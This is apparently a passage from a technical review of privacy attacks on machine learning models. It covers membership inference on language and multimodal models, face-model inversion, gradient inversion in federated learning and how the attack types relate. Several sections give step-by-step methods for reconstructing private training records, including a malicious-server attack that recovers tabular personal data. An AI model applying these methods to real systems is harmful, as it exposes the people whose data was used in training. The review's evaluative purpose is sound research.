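Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures, audio or video. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) checked recent test sets for these models by feeding standard image statistics, such as textures and local patterns, to a simple classifier. Without querying any target model, the classifier reached AUCs of 98.6% to 99.9% on four sets of pictures from the VL-MIA family. The best published attacks had reached 74.0% to 94.2% on the three sets that had a published figure to compare.

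The images in LAION-MI passed the same check. The classifier detected 1.1% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, about what guessing would give. Das and colleagues had done much better on that set by using the captions, so a test set can have well-matched images but badly mismatched captions.

Results on the text sets were more mixed. On a harder version of WikiMIA, the best published attack had an AUC of 64.0%, against 57.7% for the blind baseline. The best published attack also beat the blind baseline on two VL-MIA text sets. An attack that beats a blind baseline may be detecting real leakage, but a stronger baseline might close the gap.

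Emelyanov and colleagues also built their own attack and tested it on random splits of the data. It creates 24 altered versions of each text and trains a classifier on how the target model's loss differs between the original and the altered versions. The classifier's AUC was 96.2% when it was trained and tested on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and ranged from 65.8% to 90.2% when it was trained on that model and tested on five others. The researchers had fine-tuned these models on small datasets of at most 7,432 examples. This is good evidence that fine-tuning data can leak, but it is little evidence about whether the billions of records used in pretraining can.

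### Are weak attacks to blame?

When the test sets are matched, attacks that need little compute mostly fail on pretraining data. The models might leak almost nothing about this data, or the attacks might be too weak to detect the leakage. None of the six attacks in CheckMIABench uses reference models, as shadow models are called in papers on language models. In the image experiments above, attacks without shadow models often missed members that LiRA found.

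Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The training text came from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment, the researchers drew a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it, so members and non-members came from the same source. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per target, about half of them trained on any given text.

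For the main comparison they followed a common rule for efficient training, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and trained for one epoch.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
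| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Every figure is above 0.5, so pretraining data leaks, and an attack with enough reference models can detect it. The AUC ranges from 0.547 to 0.699 and does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Some of the variation probably comes from the training settings. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after its first epoch, instead of 0.678. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to chance and a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each batch moves the parameters. That difference is nearly as large as most of those in the table. When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models leaked more, as expected, because they have more room to memorise.

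More reference models would have made little difference, since going from 128 to 256 models trained on each text raised the AUC by only 0.2%. As with image classifiers, the better attack depended on the number of reference models. With four, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, but with 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 compared with 0.658 for RMIA.

### Seeing the same text twice

Repeating the training data had a much larger effect on the attack than anything else in these experiments. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once through its whole dataset, and LiRA's AUC was 0.620. They then trained the same design twice through half the data, so it processed the same total amount of text. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second.

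These figures allow a rough check of the rule that the signal is proportional to epochs divided by dataset size. Converting them with the bell-curve formula that Gomez used gives a signal that doubled between the first and second passes, as the rule predicts. But halving the data raised the signal by only about 7% after one pass, where the rule predicts a doubling. This is one comparison with a different attack and a different kind of model, so it doesn't refute the rule for CLIP. It is consistent with the objection that, with small batches, a record's direct effect on the model doesn't depend on how much other data there is.

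Dataset size mattered more after the model had trained on the data several times. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on 7 million texts, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. On about 500,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and was nearly perfect after 13.

Repetition mostly improved average performance. In the 44-million-parameter experiment, LiRA caught no more members at strict false-positive rates after the second pass than after the first, and it caught fewer at the strictest rates. The rise from 0.620 to 0.744 means that a typical member became easier to tell from a typical non-member, but not that an attacker could identify more members with near certainty.

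### Decisions that change with the random seed

Hayes and colleagues also tested how much a correct decision about a single text depends on luck. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of training, and attacked each copy with the same reference models. The AUC hardly changed from copy to copy (0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007), but the decisions about individual texts varied. At a 2% false-positive rate, LiRA's decisions across the copies were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips for about 18% of members.

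Even at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 15% of the members that LiRA correctly identified were of this kind. Hayes and colleagues argue that such a hit is a chance result of the random seed and doesn't support a reliable claim about the text, which matters to a court or an auditor deciding how much weight to give a flag. As with the retrained image classifiers, the instability offers little reassurance to the person whose text was identified.

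The variation comes partly from when a text appeared in training. In a separate experiment on the 140-million-parameter model, texts from the last part of training were easier to identify than earlier ones, which the model had partly forgotten. Longer texts and texts with unusual words also tended to be more exposed. CheckMIABench spreads its members evenly over training up to the checkpoint, so most of them appeared long before it. A test that took members only from the last few thousand steps might find a signal that the average hides.

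### A real signal that is expensive to read

Both sets of results cover models of similar size trained for roughly one pass over the data. On Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the attacks that don't use reference models had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. On Hayes and colleagues' models in the same range, LiRA, which does use them, reached 0.547 to 0.699. The comparison isn't exact, since the studies used different data and training recipes, and CheckMIABench didn't run a reference-model attack because of the compute required. Still, the best explanation is that an attacker can detect the small effect of training only after using other models to measure how predictable the text is.

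Those measurements take a lot of computation. The largest model in the study trained on about 20 billion tokens, so its 128 reference models needed about 2.6 trillion, more than OLMo 7B's entire training set. Doing the same for OLMo 7B would take roughly 320 trillion tokens. Hayes and colleagues also gave the attacker the developer's training recipe and data from the same pool, including the texts being tested, so their AUCs are a better estimate of what a very well-equipped auditor could find than of what an outsider could.

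It is hard to predict how well membership attacks would work on the largest current models, which are far bigger than any target in these studies. CheckMIABench stops at 7 billion parameters and uses only attacks that need little compute, and the reference-model results stop at 1 billion. In those results, the AUC rose and fell as models and data grew together, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Larger datasets should make each text harder to detect, but larger models memorise more, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger at a few hundred billion parameters.

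Both studies also looked mainly at ordinary web text that the model saw about once. Developers may repeat some sources many times, and they usually fine-tune a model on much smaller collections before release. Results on repeated passes and on fine-tuned multimodal models suggest that such data is the most exposed, so an AUC near 0.5 on a random sample of pretraining text is weak evidence that the fine-tuning data is safe.

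## Are reconstruction attacks as successful as reported?

Much of the doubt about published success rates for reconstruction attacks comes from how researchers decide that a reconstructed image counts as a success. In a membership attack, the attacker already has a record and guesses whether it was in the training data, so each guess is either right or wrong. A reconstruction attacker has to produce the record itself. Experimenters can check text from a language model word for word against the training data, but there is no obvious standard for how closely a reconstructed face must resemble the original.

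### How model inversion works

Suppose a company trains a face recogniser on photographs of 530 people, and an attacker wants to know what one of them looks like. The attacker usually has the model's parameters and a large collection of public faces that includes none of the 530.

1. The attacker trains an image generator on the public faces. The generator, G, turns a short list of numbers, w, into a realistic face, G(w).
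2. The attacker starts from a random list, shows the resulting face to the target model, and reads the probability the model gives to the chosen person, y.
3. The attacker computes −log P(y | G(w)) + λ × L(w). The first term is the target's loss on the face with y as the correct label, so it falls as the target becomes more confident. The second is a penalty for lists that tend to produce unrealistic pictures, and λ sets its weight.
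4. The attacker changes the list slightly in the direction that lowers this total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it stops falling.

An attacker without the parameters can't calculate the best direction in step 4, but can use trial and error, for example by mutating many lists and keeping the best.

Early attacks changed the pixels directly, without a generator. The results often looked like random noise, yet classifiers gave them the chosen label with over 90% confidence. A generator limits the search to pictures that look like faces. But it would produce a plausible face even if the target model leaked nothing, so a realistic picture isn't evidence of a leak.

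### Ten attacks under one protocol

*SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten attacks and sorts them by three properties: whether the target dataset is fixed or arrives during training, whether the attacker has the model's parameters or only its outputs, and what other data the attacker has.

| What the attacker works from | Attacks |
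|---|---|
| Parameters of a finished model | MI-Face, DeepDream, DeepInversion, Bias-Rec |
| Parameters of a finished model, and similar data | Revealer, KEDMI, PLGMI |
| Outputs of a finished model, and similar data | Inv-Alignment |
| Outputs before and after an update, and data from the same source | Updates-Leak |
| The gradient sent during training | Deep-Leakage |

Revealer, KEDMI and PLGMI use a generator as described above. MI-Face searches over pixels, and DeepDream and DeepInversion add penalties that favour pictures with natural-looking statistics. Inv-Alignment trains a second network to turn the target's probabilities back into a picture.

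Wen and colleagues require each attack to return as many pictures as the training set contains, and they score the results in two ways. The first score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the two collections as a whole. A standard image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the FID is the distance between bell curves fitted to the features of each collection, so lower is better. For the second score, they match each reconstruction to the most similar training picture of the same person. They then report the average similarity and the coverage, which is the share of training pictures that at least one reconstruction matched. An attack that returned 1,000 near-copies of one photograph would do well on similarity but cover only 0.1% of a 1,000-picture training set.

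The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA. They also measured memorisation, the chance that a model classifies a picture correctly after training on it minus the chance without that training. No attack recovered the training set exactly. The three attacks that use generators had by far the lowest FID on these photographs.

For those three attacks, the researchers also used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge the reconstructions. They chose 1,000 photographs that were in all six training sets and showed GPT-4o each one with six reconstructions, one from each size of training set. GPT-4o picked the most similar reconstruction, and the researchers took the majority of five answers for each photograph. Random picking would select each size for about 167 photographs.

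| Training pictures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| FID, Revealer | 117 | 103 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| FID, PLGMI | 128 | 108 | 105 | 98 | 85 | 85 |
| GPT-4o's picks, Revealer | 349 | 182 | 188 | 133 | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4o's picks, PLGMI | 325 | 133 | 162 | 192 | 120 | 68 |

FID improves as the training set grows and memorisation falls, whereas GPT-4o ranks reconstructions from the smallest set best. FID measures how closely a collection as a whole resembles a set of real faces, and it tends to be higher, meaning worse, for small collections, so it is a weaker guide here than GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues conclude that models that memorise more are more vulnerable to reconstruction.

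That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate memorisation from the number of photographs per person. The smallest set probably had one photograph of each person. That would explain why its memorisation score is exactly 1, since a model can't recognise someone it has never seen, and why coverage is 100% even for MI-Face, whose pictures barely resemble faces. With 20 photographs of a person, the attack targets their common features and is less likely to match any one photograph, although the person's appearance may be just as exposed.

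GPT-4o also had to pick one of the six pictures even if all of them were poor, so its choices rank the attacks' results but don't show whether any attack succeeded. The ranking differed between types of network, too. On Swin, a newer type, GPT-4o picked the 2,000-picture model 435 times and the 1,000-picture model 101 times.

Another experiment gives better evidence that some attacks extract information from the target model. Wen and colleagues added a black square to the corner of some training pictures, and Revealer and DeepInversion reproduced it. Inv-Alignment never did, even when the attacker's own data contained pictures with the square, so it can't be making full use of what the model had learned.

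### The standard test of success

Most papers on model inversion use a different criterion. The experimenter trains a second classifier on the same private photographs and runs it on the reconstructions. A reconstruction counts as a success if the second classifier also labels it as the chosen person. The reasoning is that a picture that two separately trained models both assign to the same person must contain something real about that person.

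*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model-inversion benchmark unrelated to the membership benchmark of the same name described earlier, used this test as its main measure for 12 attacks and seven defences. On face pictures 64 pixels wide, PLGMI had a success rate of 99.8% and an FID of 74, while PPA had 84.4% and 31. PLGMI therefore looks like the stronger attack, although PPA's lower FID suggests that its pictures are more realistic. Higher resolution reduced the success rate of LOKT, an attack that needs only the target's predicted label, from 83.4% at 64 pixels to 32.8% at 224. Published papers usually test an attack only at the resolution it was designed for, which hides such drops.

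Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that the second classifier is a poor test of reconstructions because it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the target. Their argument is based on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. In the familiar kind, a change too small for a person to notice makes the model change its answer. In the less familiar kind, called Type I, the input changes so much that a person would give a different answer, but the model's answer stays the same. A failed reconstruction that the target still accepts is a Type I example by definition, since the target identifies it as the chosen person and a human observer wouldn't. Attackers also make such examples using the search in step 4, which adjusts an input to raise a fixed model's confidence.

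Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained on similar data for the same task, so a picture that fools the target may fool the second classifier too. To test this, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that had failed to capture the person and counted how many the second classifier accepted. For comparison, they gave each of a set of ordinary photographs of strangers a randomly chosen name from the private dataset.

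| Attack and second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Strangers' photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| PPA, Inception-v3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| PPA, MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLGMI, FaceNet | 97.6% | 0.0% |

These figures show that the standard test accepts most failures, but they are weaker evidence about why. The second classifier has to choose one of several hundred people and can't answer "none of them". A reconstruction with the right age, hair and face shape may be closer to the target than to anyone else in the dataset, even if nobody would mistake it for that person. The classifier would then accept it because of a real but partial leak. A stranger given a random name has no such resemblance, so photographs of people who look like the target would make a better comparison.

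### Replacing the classifier with a language model

Ho and colleagues propose judging reconstructions with a general-purpose model instead of one trained for the same task as the target. They give the reconstruction and four real photographs of the person to Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images, and ask whether they all show the same individual. In a test on real photographs of celebrities, Gemini's output was yes for 93.8% of matching sets and 4.4% of mismatched ones. Judging all 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

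Ho and colleagues then re-examined 27 set-ups, 23 with ordinary target models and four with defended ones. Of the reconstructions that Gemini judged to be failures, the standard test accepted 41% to 99% on the ordinary models and 15% to 41% on the defended ones. The table gives a sample. Unless noted, the generator was trained on pictures of faces from Flickr.

| Attack and target | Success, standard test | Success, Gemini | Failures accepted by the standard test |
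|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18 | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18, generator trained on artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | 88.7% | 48.5% | 88.5% |
| PLGMI, VGG16, generator trained on CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| LOMMA, VGG16, generator trained on CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

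The standard test barely distinguishes successful reconstructions from failed ones. For PLGMI with the CelebA generator, it accepted 98.5% of the pictures that Gemini accepted and 99.5% of those that Gemini rejected. With that generator, it also ranks PLGMI above LOMMA, while Gemini ranks LOMMA higher. Attacks did best when the generator had been trained on photographs of other people from the same collection as the private data, so their success depends heavily on how well the attacker's public data match the private data.

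The choice of test also affects how well defences appear to work. On a ResNet-101 target, PPA succeeded 84.7% of the time by the standard test. Freezing the early layers of a pretrained network cut this to 34.2%, and removing some of the network's internal shortcuts cut it to 42.5%. When Gemini judged the results, PPA succeeded 28.7% of the time with no defence, 25.1% with the early layers frozen, and 18.4% with the shortcuts removed. Ho and colleagues suggest that freezing makes the target less like the second classifier, so fewer bad pictures pass the standard test even though the attacker learns almost as much as before.

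Gemini also misjudges some reconstructions. Ho and colleagues asked four people to label 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the pictures that people called successes, but also 22.9% of those they called failures, five times its error rate on real photographs. In a separate comparison with human judgment, the error rate was 15.1% for Gemini and 43.7% for the standard test. Gemini is therefore more accurate, but 43.7% is lower than the standard test's figure for 22 of the 23 undefended set-ups. One reason could be that Ho and colleagues dropped the 85 pictures that people disagreed about, so the remaining failures were clearer and easier for any test to reject.

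These errors matter most when the success rate is low. Gemini's 28.4% for PPA implies a true rate of only about 8% if it wrongly accepts 22.9% of failures, about 17% if it wrongly accepts 15.1%, and about 30% if it wrongly accepts none. No single correction fits every set-up, because Gemini accepted only 1.6% of the pictures from the artwork generator, so it can't have wrongly accepted 15% of the failures there. Rewording the question to Gemini also moved the PPA result by about three percentage points.

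An attack that scores above 90% on the standard test may actually succeed 8% or 80% of the time, so the rankings in MIBench, like those in most earlier papers, need to be redone with a new test before anyone relies on them. But inversion can work: at best, about four in five of the likenesses produced by an attack with a well-matched generator passed Gemini's check.

### Gradient inversion in federated learning

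In federated learning, several organisations or devices train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update on its own records, and the server combines the updates. In the simplest version, the update is a gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. In gradient inversion, the server tries to reconstruct the records from the gradient.

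1. The server receives the gradient g* that a participant computed on a private picture.
2. The server creates a picture of random noise, x, and computes the gradient g(x) that it would have produced.
3. The server measures the mismatch as 1 − cos(g(x), g*), which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It adds a penalty for jagged differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. The server adjusts x to lower the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

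In some networks, an attacker can recover a record exactly from the gradients. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds a constant called the bias. If only one record activates a neuron, the gradient for each weight is an error signal times the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. For a record with an age of 40 and 12 years of schooling, and an error signal of 0.5, the gradients are 20, 6 and 0.5, and dividing the first two by the third gives 40 and 12. If several records activate the neuron, the division gives a weighted mixture of those records, which the attacker has to separate.

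*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three families of attack. Attacks that match gradients, as in the steps above, need the fewest assumptions but got worse with larger batches, larger pictures, deeper networks and better-trained models. They did worse at reconstructing a single picture from a ResNet-50 than 64 pictures from the smaller ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues also prove that an upper limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of batch size times picture size. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that the mismatch between gradients is smooth and has a single lowest point. That is unrealistic for a neural network.

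Attacks that search through a pretrained generator produced clear pictures of the right kind of object regardless of batch size. Guo and colleagues then replaced the real gradients with random noise and gave the attack only the correct label. One attack still produced similar pictures, so the generator and the label had supplied nearly everything. The same attack failed on CIFAR-100, whose images looked unlike the generator's training data. As with model inversion, a convincing picture was weak evidence of what the target had leaked.

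Attacks in the third family solve for the records exactly, but they require the server to tamper with the model. Robbing the Fed adds a specially built layer to the front of the model so that each picture activates a different set of neurons. It recovered at least 60 of 64 pictures on each of three datasets, at batch sizes from 1 to 64. A participant who inspected the model would see the extra layer.

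### An honest server and a modern image model

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested what a server can learn by inspecting the updates while following the rules. Most of the team work at Scaleout Systems, which makes federated-learning software. They gave the attacker the correct labels and, except in the ResNet-18 tests, batches of one or two pictures. They also strengthened the standard attack by recovering the exact averages that some networks use to normalise a batch. A network calculates these averages from the current batch in "training mode", while it uses fixed averages in "inference mode".

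| Target model | Pictures in the batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 1 | Rough shapes and colours |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 2 | Almost pure noise |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 1 | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1 | Noise |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to small CIFAR-10 pictures | 1 | Accurate reconstruction |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Recognisable content |
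| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Failure in training mode, success in inference mode |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | 1 | Failure in training mode, faint structure in inference mode |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | 1 | Failure in both modes |

They conclude that this method is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern image models, even when the gradients come from a single picture. To check that a poor search hadn't caused the failures, they moved in small steps from random noise to the true picture and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often lowers the gradient mismatch more, the gradients don't guide the attacker towards the true picture. For YOLOv8-nano, a random step did better at 97% of steps in training mode and at none in inference mode, which matches the attack results.

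That check supports the conclusion for object detectors but not for the models in the first four rows. On full-size ImageNet pictures, the true direction beat the random ones for every model, including those that resisted the attack. The claim about modern classifiers therefore depends on failed attacks. Each setting also used only one picture, which the team had chosen because Swin-T leaked it. Showing how often reconstruction succeeds would take many pictures, chosen separately for each model.

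Valadi and colleagues state two other limits. They excluded attackers who have learned from similar data what the private pictures look like. An earlier attack they cite, GradViT, used such knowledge to reconstruct full-size pictures from vision-transformer gradients. They also warn that medical-imaging projects often use small networks and low-resolution pictures, similar to the cases where the attack worked.

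### Attacks that still succeed

Recent successful attacks make different assumptions. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) present one called VGIA in *No More Guessing* and describe two from 2025, SPEAR++ and their own CTP.

| Attack | Server | Data and model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR++ (2025) | Follows the rules | Fully connected layer, with fewer records in a batch than inputs per record, as is usual for pictures and text | Batches of up to about 200 |
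| CTP (2025) | Chooses harmful parameters | Fully connected layer, pictures | Up to 1,024 ImageNet pictures in 10 rounds |
| VGIA (2026) | Chooses harmful parameters | Fully connected network, tables of personal data, known range for each column | All 2,048 records in 11 rounds |

In VGIA, the server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds only to records on one side of a threshold, and the thresholds cut the data into parallel slices. The server rescales the gradients and subtracts one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's, which leaves only the contribution of the records in the slice between their thresholds. It drops empty slices and cuts the others more finely in the next round.

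The server also has to detect when a slice holds exactly one record, because a wrong row in a table of incomes looks as plausible as a right one. To check this, it changes the last layer at random between rounds, which changes how strongly each record contributes. A slice with one record gives the same list of numbers in both rounds, apart from a scaling factor, while a slice with several records gives a different mixture each time. On US census income data, CTP had about 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but 30% of its reconstructions were false and the server couldn't identify which. VGIA made no false reconstructions in that experiment and had confirmed all 2,048 records by round 12.

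The attack works against the simplest form of federated learning, in which each participant sends one gradient computed on all its records and uses the server's parameters without checking them. Diana and colleagues call it less detectable than CTP because it allows the model's parameters to change between rounds, whereas CTP assumes they stay fixed. But any participant who inspected the parameters would easily notice 1,000 neurons with identical weights.

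None of these results contradicts the finding by Valadi and colleagues, who tested a gradient-matching search on convolutional networks and transformers, with an honest server. But organisations deciding whether to join a federation may have other kinds of data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared parameters might reveal patient information, and the project was not extended. The records were tables, so experiments on photographs provide little evidence about that risk. A method that shows the server only the sum of the updates wouldn't protect the providers from each other, since either one could subtract its own update from the total.

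## Does a model that leaks under one attack leak under others?

Many audits run only membership inference and treat the result as a measure of overall privacy risk. Dodd and colleagues call membership inference the primary tool for measuring what a model leaks, and add that it sets a bound on how well other attacks can do. If so, a hospital whose model resists membership inference needn't worry that someone will reconstruct its records.

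### The argument for relying on membership

An attacker who can make a model output exact training records can also learn whether a particular record was in the training data, by looking for it in the output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model can only have memorised a passage it trained on, so extracting the passage also shows membership. So if nobody can infer membership, nobody can reconstruct the data either.

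An audit that reports only the AUC could miss a leak that affects few records. If an attacker can reconstruct 1% of the training set and has to guess about every other record, the corresponding membership attack has an AUC of only 0.505, which is too close to 0.5 for CheckMIABench to distinguish from chance.

A bigger problem is that "nobody can infer membership" is a claim about every possible attack, while an audit runs only a few. A successful attack shows the least a model leaks, but limiting what other attacks could achieve requires knowing the most it leaks, and a failed attack shows that only if no better attack exists. For example, LiRA's AUC was 50.7%, near chance, on the random forest trained on location histories, but flagging every correctly classified record as a member would have given about 73%. Another kind of attack could exploit leakage that a failed membership attack missed.

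Even the best membership attack doesn't bound the success of another attack if the other attacker knows more. Suppose a model reveals the exact sum of 1,000 people's incomes. Someone who knows 999 of the incomes can subtract them to get the last one exactly, but someone who knows only one person's income can hardly tell whether it is part of the sum. More generally, Salem and colleagues proved that resistance to the ordinary membership game, with randomly drawn records, doesn't imply resistance to a reconstruction attacker who knows every record but one. The bound holds if the membership attacker has the same knowledge.

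They also proved that a model's vulnerability to membership inference doesn't imply vulnerability to property inference, or vice versa. For example, a model could reveal that 80% of the patients in its training data smoke without revealing whether any particular patient is in that data.

Differential privacy does provide an upper bound on attack success. With a negligible δ, no membership attacker can have an advantage above (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 for ε = 1 but 0.9993 for ε = 8. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) showed that the bounds on those three risks can take the same form, whereas earlier conversions from ε were inconsistent and too pessimistic. But the developer must prove the value of ε from the training procedure, because an ε estimated from a membership attack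 is only a lower bound and can't be used to limit the success of any attack.

### From membership to a missing attribute

Conversely, an attacker can use a membership attack to infer a record's one missing attribute. The attacker fills in each possible value, runs the attack on each completed record, and keeps the value whose record looks most like a member of the training set.

Yeom and colleagues proved that using a membership attack to infer a missing attribute gives an advantage of at least the membership advantage divided by the number of values the attribute can take. With ten values and a membership advantage of 0.30, the attribute advantage would be at least 0.03. But their theorem uses a modified membership advantage, measured on records whose missing value the attacker has guessed. An attack that works well on ordinary non-members may still fail on these records.

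Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a model that leaks under one attack also leaks under others. They ran five membership attacks on classifiers trained on location check-ins, shopping records and CIFAR images reduced to 50 numbers each. They then tested the attacks on non-members made by changing a few entries in real members' records. On the location data, the loss-threshold attack had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level, when one to three of a record's 467 entries differed, and 0.7 when ten did. Retraining the attack classifiers on such near-copies didn't solve the problem.

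A classifier usually gives almost the same answer for almost the same input. Training on a shopper's record raises the model's confidence on that record and on similar ones, including a copy with one purchase removed. A random non-member is usually far from every training record, so the model may be much less confident on it. Most of a membership attack's success comes from that distance, which doesn't help an attacker decide whether the shopper bought one particular item.

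Zhao and colleagues then hid the 15 most informative entries of each shopping or location record and had three attacks fill them in. For the pictures, they hid five numbers. The advantage is the success rate on members minus the rate on non-members, so it excludes anything an attacker could infer from patterns in the population.

| Data | Best advantage, all hidden entries correct | Best advantage, approximately correct |
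|---|---|---|
| Locations, 30 classes | 0.0008 | 0.161 |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 0.00001 | 0.037 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.005 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0008 | 0.045 |

Getting all 15 entries right is hard because there are 32,768 possible combinations, but the researchers report only slightly better results with one entry hidden. The approximate test is easy. For shopping and location records, an attack passes if it gets at most 7 of the 15 entries wrong, which random guessing would do half the time. An advantage of 0.161 is therefore a real but imprecise leak.

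These results apply to classifiers and to the attacks available in 2021, which didn't include LiRA. Yeom and colleagues had succeeded with attribute inference on regression models, which predict a number and so give an attacker much more to compare than a class label does. For example, an attacker who knows that a patient's true dose was 34.7 mg can try each possible genotype and see which one brings the model's prediction closest to that dose.

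Jebreel and colleagues point out that even a perfect membership attack can't always reveal a target's hidden attribute. If two members share every detail the attacker knows but differ in that attribute, the attack will identify both completed records as members, and the attacker can't tell which one belongs to the target.

Reconstructing whole records this way is harder still, because the attacker has to test a huge number of candidates. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that it can work if the attacker designs the data distribution and so has a finite list of candidates. For a training set of 1,000 records and a failure probability of about 1%, their construction uses 100 million candidates and needs a false-positive rate of around one in 10 billion. At the usual false-positive rate of 0.1%, the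 attacker would get about 100,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real members. The theorem covers a worst case and doesn't show that membership inference leads to reconstruction on ordinary data.

### Text that an attacker can detect but not extract

Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference with extraction on a 140-million-parameter language model trained once on about 7 million texts. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data; 713 of them were. For each text, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. From that they worked out how many attempts an attacker would need to get those 50 tokens.

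The easiest member to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being extracted per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between the two attacks and conclude that the attacks capture different signals of memorisation.

LiRA tests for a change in the probability of a text, while extraction requires the probability to be high. Suppose training raises the average probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 6% to 10%. The whole passage becomes about 120 billion times as likely, which LiRA may easily detect, but the model's chance of producing it is still only 1 in 10^50. A famous quotation might have a high probability with or without one particular copy in the training data, so an attacker could extract it without learning whether that copy was there.

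The experiment is good evidence that a successful membership attack doesn't imply successful extraction, but weak evidence that the two are uncorrelated, because almost nothing was extractable and the sample contained only texts with very high membership scores. A fairer test would need a model that had memorised some passages word for word, perhaps because they were repeated in its training data. Cooper and colleagues describe extraction from language models as relatively straightforward but reliable membership inference as extremely hard, so an audit that relied on membership attacks alone could miss passages that anyone could extract.

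### Four types of attack on the same models

Researchers had mostly studied each type of attack separately until Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *ML-DOCTOR*, ran membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference and model stealing on the same models. They trained 20 target models, one for each combination of five network architectures and four image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), UTKFace and CelebA (faces), and STL10 (animals and vehicles). Every model classified all its training pictures correctly, but test accuracy ranged from 52% to 92%.

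Membership inference worked better and model stealing worked worse on the datasets the researchers considered more complex. They measured stealing by agreement, the share of new pictures on which the stolen copy and the target model give the same answer. For a ResNet-18, agreement was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 52.4% on STL10. Across the 20 models, the correlation between membership accuracy and stealing agreement was −0.82.

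Overfitting could explain why models that are more vulnerable to membership inference are less vulnerable to model stealing. A model that has memorised its training pictures is unusually confident about them, which helps an attacker identify them. Its answers on new pictures also depend partly on quirks of the training set. An attacker who builds a copy using different pictures can reproduce the general patterns but not the effects of those quirks, so the copy often disagrees with the original model.

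The correlation is weaker evidence than 20 models would suggest. Models trained on the same dataset had similar test accuracy whatever their architecture, so the comparison is mostly between four datasets. The attacker also had about 3,250 images for STL10 but 17,500 for Fashion-MNIST, and that difference alone could make STL10 models harder to copy. A second experiment, on UTKFace and CelebA, avoids this problem by changing only the length of training. As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, membership inference became more effective and model stealing less effective, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

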